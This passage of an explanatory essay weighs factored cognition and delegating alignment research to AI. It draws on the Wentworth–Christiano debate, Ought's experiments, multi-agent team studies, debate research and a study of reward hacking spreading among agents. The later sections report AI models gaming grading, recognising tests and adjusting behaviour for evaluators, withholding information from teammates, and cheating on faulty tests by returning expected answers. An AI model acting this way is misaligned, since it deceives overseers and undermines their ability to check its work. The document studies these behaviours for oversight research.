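Others questioned whether human institutions are the right comparison. One commenter suggested looking at programs or insects instead, and said that the lawyer and business owner have trouble because two human brains communicate slowly. The commenter also said that in chess and other fields, humans start out better than machines, then teams of humans and machines beat either alone, and finally human input only makes the machine's choices worse. Chess has a fixed definition of winning, however, so the human never has to tell the machine what they want.

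Another commenter cited the immune system, in which billions of cells with the same genetic code defend the body though none of them understands the task. Wentworth replied that making HCH capable is easy if nothing else matters. Each person could act as a transistor, and together they could run an advanced AI program. But they would understand nothing about what it was doing, so the result would be useless for alignment. A successful ant colony or computer program is therefore weak evidence for factored cognition, which also requires subtasks that people can understand and supervise.

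### Whether checking work is easier than producing it

Workers can catch bad splits and misleading messages only if they can tell good work from bad. Christiano and Wentworth argued about this in 2022 in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post by Jan Leike of OpenAI. Leike proposed building a system that helps people find better alignment techniques, rather than trying to solve alignment once and for all. Wentworth objected that selecting research because it looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer.

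Christiano said that whether work is easier to evaluate than to produce depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise good work far more easily than they can produce it, and he placed alignment between those fields and fields where judging work is about as hard as producing it. Wentworth thought the difference was predictable, because checking is easy where researchers have already found precise definitions of the things they study. In his view, alignment researchers haven't. Christiano replied that recognising a good definition is also easier than finding one.

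Wentworth then argued that, of all possible ten-page documents that would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, only a small fraction would actually be good. Another commenter supposed, for illustration, that 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to human proposals, which aren't nearly that hopeless. Wentworth said that human authors can examine how they reached an idea and don't have to rely on how it looks, whereas an AI might find it easier to fake reasoning that people can follow than to use such reasoning. The counting argument leaves out this difference in what the author knows. It also assumes that every promising document is equally likely, and neither people nor trained models write that way.

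Christiano thought that how well people can evaluate alignment research "absolutely determines" whether delegating it is easier than doing it. He understood Wentworth to believe that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is nearly perfect, which seemed obviously wrong to him. By the end of the exchange, Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

#### Fridges, chairs and the difference from Christiano

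In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth also disputes a common reason for thinking that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so Wentworth argues that people have generalized from a special case.

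Wentworth's example of a problem outside NP was choosing the fridge that best fit his long-term values. He can't write down a test for this, and if an AI gave him a proof that one fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about his values. A commenter objected that this isn't a problem in the complexity-theory sense. If Wentworth could write a formula that quickly scored each fridge, the problem would be easy, because he could score them all and pick the best. The objection is right about the mathematics, but Wentworth's practical point still holds, because more computing power doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to check.

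In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced his disagreement with Christiano to a "delta", a small difference in belief that accounts for many others. His best guess was that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. On that view, delegation works, and people may as well delegate recursively, as in HCH. Wentworth thinks that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. He gave "approximately-zero probability" to Christiano being basically right about how easy checking is. He still thought outsourcing most alignment work to AI had a real chance of succeeding, though he wouldn't usually expect it to.

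Christiano, who had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety while working for the US government, didn't reply, but others objected to Wentworth's account of his views. One said that Christiano thinks hiring is hard precisely because it is hard to verify that someone is good at their job. Shah complained that the post replaces the claim that checking is *easier* than producing with the claim that it is *easy*. He said that hidden flaws in his fridge would matter to the argument only if making a better fridge from scratch were easier than noticing them. Another commenter said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one.

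Wentworth responded with an example about chairs. He had often sat at a desk until his neck hurt, and only later worked out that the screen had kept it at an awkward angle. Manufacturers make chairs that hold people up because buyers can check that, but buyers may not think to check the things that cause pain after several hours. He expects that with AI, too, people can outsource the properties they know how to check, but that those won't include everything needed to survive.

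A critic accused Wentworth of treating "some important properties are hard to check" as if it meant "most are". Wentworth said he needs only one such property, as long as people's survival depends on it, and gave the example of whether an AI is strategically deceiving them. The critic replied that deception takes many forms, some of them detectable. Developers who catch the simple forms learn something about their training process, and can stop or change it before worse ones appear. This would help if the detectable forms tend to come first, but neither of them could show that they do.

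Shah's own case for delegation doesn't depend on checking being easy. Suppose AI progress is fairly gradual, and people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and must align ones four times as smart. If they failed to align the first group, more research by humans alone probably won't save them. If they succeeded, they are better off using those AIs for the research. But Shah gives little attention here to the case that worries Wentworth most, in which the AIs mean well and people still ask for the wrong thing or accept work with a flaw nobody noticed.

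Later writers have mostly tried to identify which research people can check. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, which should make people more optimistic about automating those kinds. One commenter on the essay still sees a reason to worry, because companies can ultimately judge work on AI capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong.

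*Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), summarises Christiano's view as of November 2026. He expects better graders, and fixes for models that game their grading, to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution themselves. That plan still relies on delegation, and the AIs may know when someone is checking their work. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

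## What the experiments show, with people and with AI systems

Ought ran the experiment that Wentworth cites from September to November 2018, using problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require both a mathematical idea and working code. A simple one asks for the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer worked for ten minutes in shared notes and a shared code editor, then handed both to someone who hadn't seen any of the work. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer.

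In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, or about seven turns. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so many problems got no more time than one person would have needed. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five people, so 15 problems got 50 minutes or less. Failures on those 15 are weak evidence against factored cognition. The total still looks poor, because 48 hours of solo work at the estimated speeds would be enough for 32 to 144 problems.

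The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. One line of their code stored the wrong value for a number's first digit, and nobody fixed it. Goldhaber and Evans think the program was too large and complicated for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes. Other chains went better. On one problem the players quickly built on each other's work and got the answer, and on another their answer was off by about one part in a hundred million.

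One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. This player made the most progress when someone had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The factored cognition hypothesis requires subtasks of this kind. Finding a bug often isn't one, because it can require understanding both the problem and the code.

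### How much the relay shows

Wentworth had heard about the relay from a participant. He remembered five-minute turns but said he wasn't sure of the figure. In his version, the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating work, until one person (usually the same one) ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. He says this basically matches the official write-up. Goldhaber and Evans also describe messy notes, but they don't describe a lone solver. In 2019 Christiano told Wentworth about a forthcoming experiment. It may have been one that Ought ran that year with software called Mosaic, in which each person saw one part of a tree of subtasks.

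Goldhaber and Evans drew a much weaker conclusion than Wentworth. They said only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such problems than the usual way of working, though they hadn't compared the two rigorously. Players might improve with practice. Goldhaber said in a comment that the choice of problems, the teams or the software could explain the failures, and that he didn't think there was much to conclude about the larger question.

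In his successful prediction, Shah guessed that a relay would be more than 50 times slower than one person on a particular problem about cubes, taking over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 turns. His intuition was that no relay would solve it unless one player could solve it alone in ten minutes. For a 45-minute problem, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the first four and work out the answer, which is very close to Wentworth's story. The experiment couldn't test the 250-hour figure, because all 40 problems together received only 48 hours of work.

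The relay passed work along a chain, whereas HCH is a tree in which the person who asks a subquestion stays with the problem, gets the answer back and combines it with others. In the relay, each player left after ten minutes, so nobody kept an overall view of the problem. But relay players could read the original problem and everyone's notes, which most workers in HCH can't. The relay was therefore harder than HCH in one way and easier in another, so its failure is only indirect evidence about how well a tree would work.

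### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's 2020 experiment did use trees, but to check arguments rather than produce them. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each estimated how likely one step was to be valid, without seeing the other steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

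The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%, since 25 of the 49 were false. But Ought chose how to combine the judgments after seeing the data, and picked the settings that worked best for its purposes. Three other settings gave 67%, 59% and 55%. With its own fitted settings, one layer of argument scored 65%, or about two fewer claims classified correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra layer helped.

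At the fitted settings, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. The average tree had just over four steps. If the steps are independent, this acceptance rate for true claims means that each sound step was accepted about 81% of the time. At that rate, a tree of 20 sound steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Deeper trees would need much more reliable judgments at each step. Adding layers might make judgments more reliable by making each step simpler, but this experiment didn't test that.

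One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only those words could easily think the activists are teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, as the rest of the review makes fairly clear, for example by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate. But the evidence was spread over the review, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters in reply.

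This is a good example of the leaky abstractions that Wentworth's supporters worry about, and it occurred with a text of about a page. But the rules caused part of the failure. If they had allowed the second expert to write "one of them has finished college" and back it up with a quotation, the judge would probably have rejected the claim. Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals in future experiments.

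Ought's staff split up the arguments, and they picked claims that suited small trees. The experiment tested whether people can supervise an argument in pieces, which is closer to the alignment question than the relay was. Ought (2023) announced that it had made Elicit a separate company, which took most of its staff, and that it expected to do little for the next few years.

### Teams of AI agents

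AI systems can now both split up a task and do the parts, which makes much larger experiments possible. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and set of tasks, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. How well one agent did alone was the most robust predictor of whether a team would help. Above a certain level of single-agent success, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of a separate set of cases, but Kim and colleagues call it a practical guide, not a universal law.

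The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), puts the threshold at a success rate of about 45%. In its experiments on financial analysis, teams in which one agent assigned work to the others did 80.8% better than a single agent. One agent could read company filings while another followed news about regulation, and the lead agent combined what they found. On a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent crafting a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only one agent did necessary work.

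In these teams a model split the work, and the tests measured capability. The results partly support both sides. Models can split some realistic work usefully, as factored cognition requires, but they also split work that they should have left whole. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The models dated from 2025. Later models may split work better, but they will also more often do well enough alone that they don't need a team.

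Comparing systems at equal compute makes sense for a company choosing software, but it doesn't test HCH, which assumes abundant labour. When total compute is fixed, each extra agent leaves less for the others, whereas every worker in HCH gets a full hour however many there are. Iterated amplification also needs only that ten copies, using ten times the compute, do somewhat better than one. A team could therefore fail Kim and colleagues' test and still be good enough for Christiano's purposes.

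Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a team of three agents with a single agent on customer-service tasks, using about 7,950 simulated conversations. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, a second operated the database, and a third advised on company policy. The researchers fixed these roles in advance, but the planning agent decided what to ask of the others. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The 45% rule predicted that a team would help in two of the comparisons, but the team lost those by 13 and 22 percentage points. In the part of the study without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while producing 5.5 times as much text.

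This result is more troubling for factored cognition than a loss at equal compute, because the extra labour brought no advantage. But the team of agents had a serious design fault. The planning agent never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. This closely matches what Wentworth means by a scarce interface, but better engineering might fix it, and Yang and Shi had built a fix that they didn't run in the full experiment.

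*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* bears on Wei Dai's argument that most coordination problems would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. It tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though they gained nothing by it. This isn't a clean test of Dai's claim, because telling a model to pursue a shared goal may not make it want that goal, but it suggests that developers can't assume models will cooperate when told to. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of models that had failed through lack of skill, which supports Shah's view that a good protocol can make a large difference.

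### A puzzle with a million steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues report the most impressive success with very small subtasks. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

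MAKER made a new call to a small model for each move. Each call got the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confusion. It kept sampling until one answer led every other answer by three votes.

If the model gets a step right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). Without voting, a model that is wrong once in 1,000 tries would make more than 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. If a move needs a three-vote lead to win, a wrong move wins about once in a billion steps, and the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9%. If the model is wrong once in 100 tries, that chance falls to about 34%, but requiring a four-vote lead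 raises it to about 99%.

This is a strong answer to the idea that small errors must ruin any long chain of work. But a majority vote only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Even in this uniform puzzle, a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds.

MAKER provides much less evidence about whether anyone can find a good split, because the researchers supplied both the steps and the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only execution, which means following a plan, and not insight, which means coming up with one. In early trials they also had agents split large multiplication problems recursively and vote on the splits. They call the results promising, but people already know how to split multiplication problems. They say a central open question is whether some important problems have no workable split, or none that anyone could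 find in practice, and those are the problems Wentworth's argument is about.

### Weaker judges and stronger models

Sandwiching experiments come closer to testing alignment, because they measure whether people can get good answers from a model they can't fully check. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model. These people did better than both the model alone and people working without it. But nobody split the questions into subtasks, and the result doesn't contradict Wentworth's lawyer example, in which the pair merely does worse than an expert would.

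Debate has done well in a setting similar to Ought's film reviews. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters chose what to bring up, and each judge saw the whole exchange, which may explain why lost context did less damage than in Ought's test. However, these judges would have understood the story if they had been able to read it, whereas a judge of advanced alignment research might not understand the research even after reading it.

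A harder problem for debate had appeared in earlier work with human debaters. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe obfuscated arguments, long arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can find. In the prime-counting example, Bob can work out which half of the range has the wrong total, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step to attack. If one step in 100 is wrong and the debater must guess, the judge will see the mistake 1% of the time. This is a much better objection to debate than Wentworth's comparison with juries, because it applies even when the judge is careful and the honest debater is very capable.

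Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The honest side can then win without much more computing power than its opponent, so it no longer has to solve an intractable problem to expose a bad argument. The proof requires the argument to be stable, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. The result is a theorem, not an experiment, and it leaves open how many real arguments are stable.

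### Cheating that spreads

According to the memetic selection argument, bad messages can spread even among workers who would behave well by themselves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

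Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings worked better when the record hadn't marked the cheat as accepted. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

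These experiments test alignment, not capability, and the agents did not split up the work. They attempted the same problems and saw each other's code, while HCH workers would see only their own question and the answers they get back. When Vaid gave a fresh agent only the written notes of an agent that had seen a cheat, most of the effect disappeared. Of these fresh agents, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record. Passing on only notes is closer to how an HCH tree passes information, so this result is fairly reassuring. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

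After one accepted cheat, 96% of the copies of one OpenAI model cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. A tree made of copies of the first model could spread a bad idea to almost every worker, while a tree made of copies of the second might stop it at the first worker that saw it.
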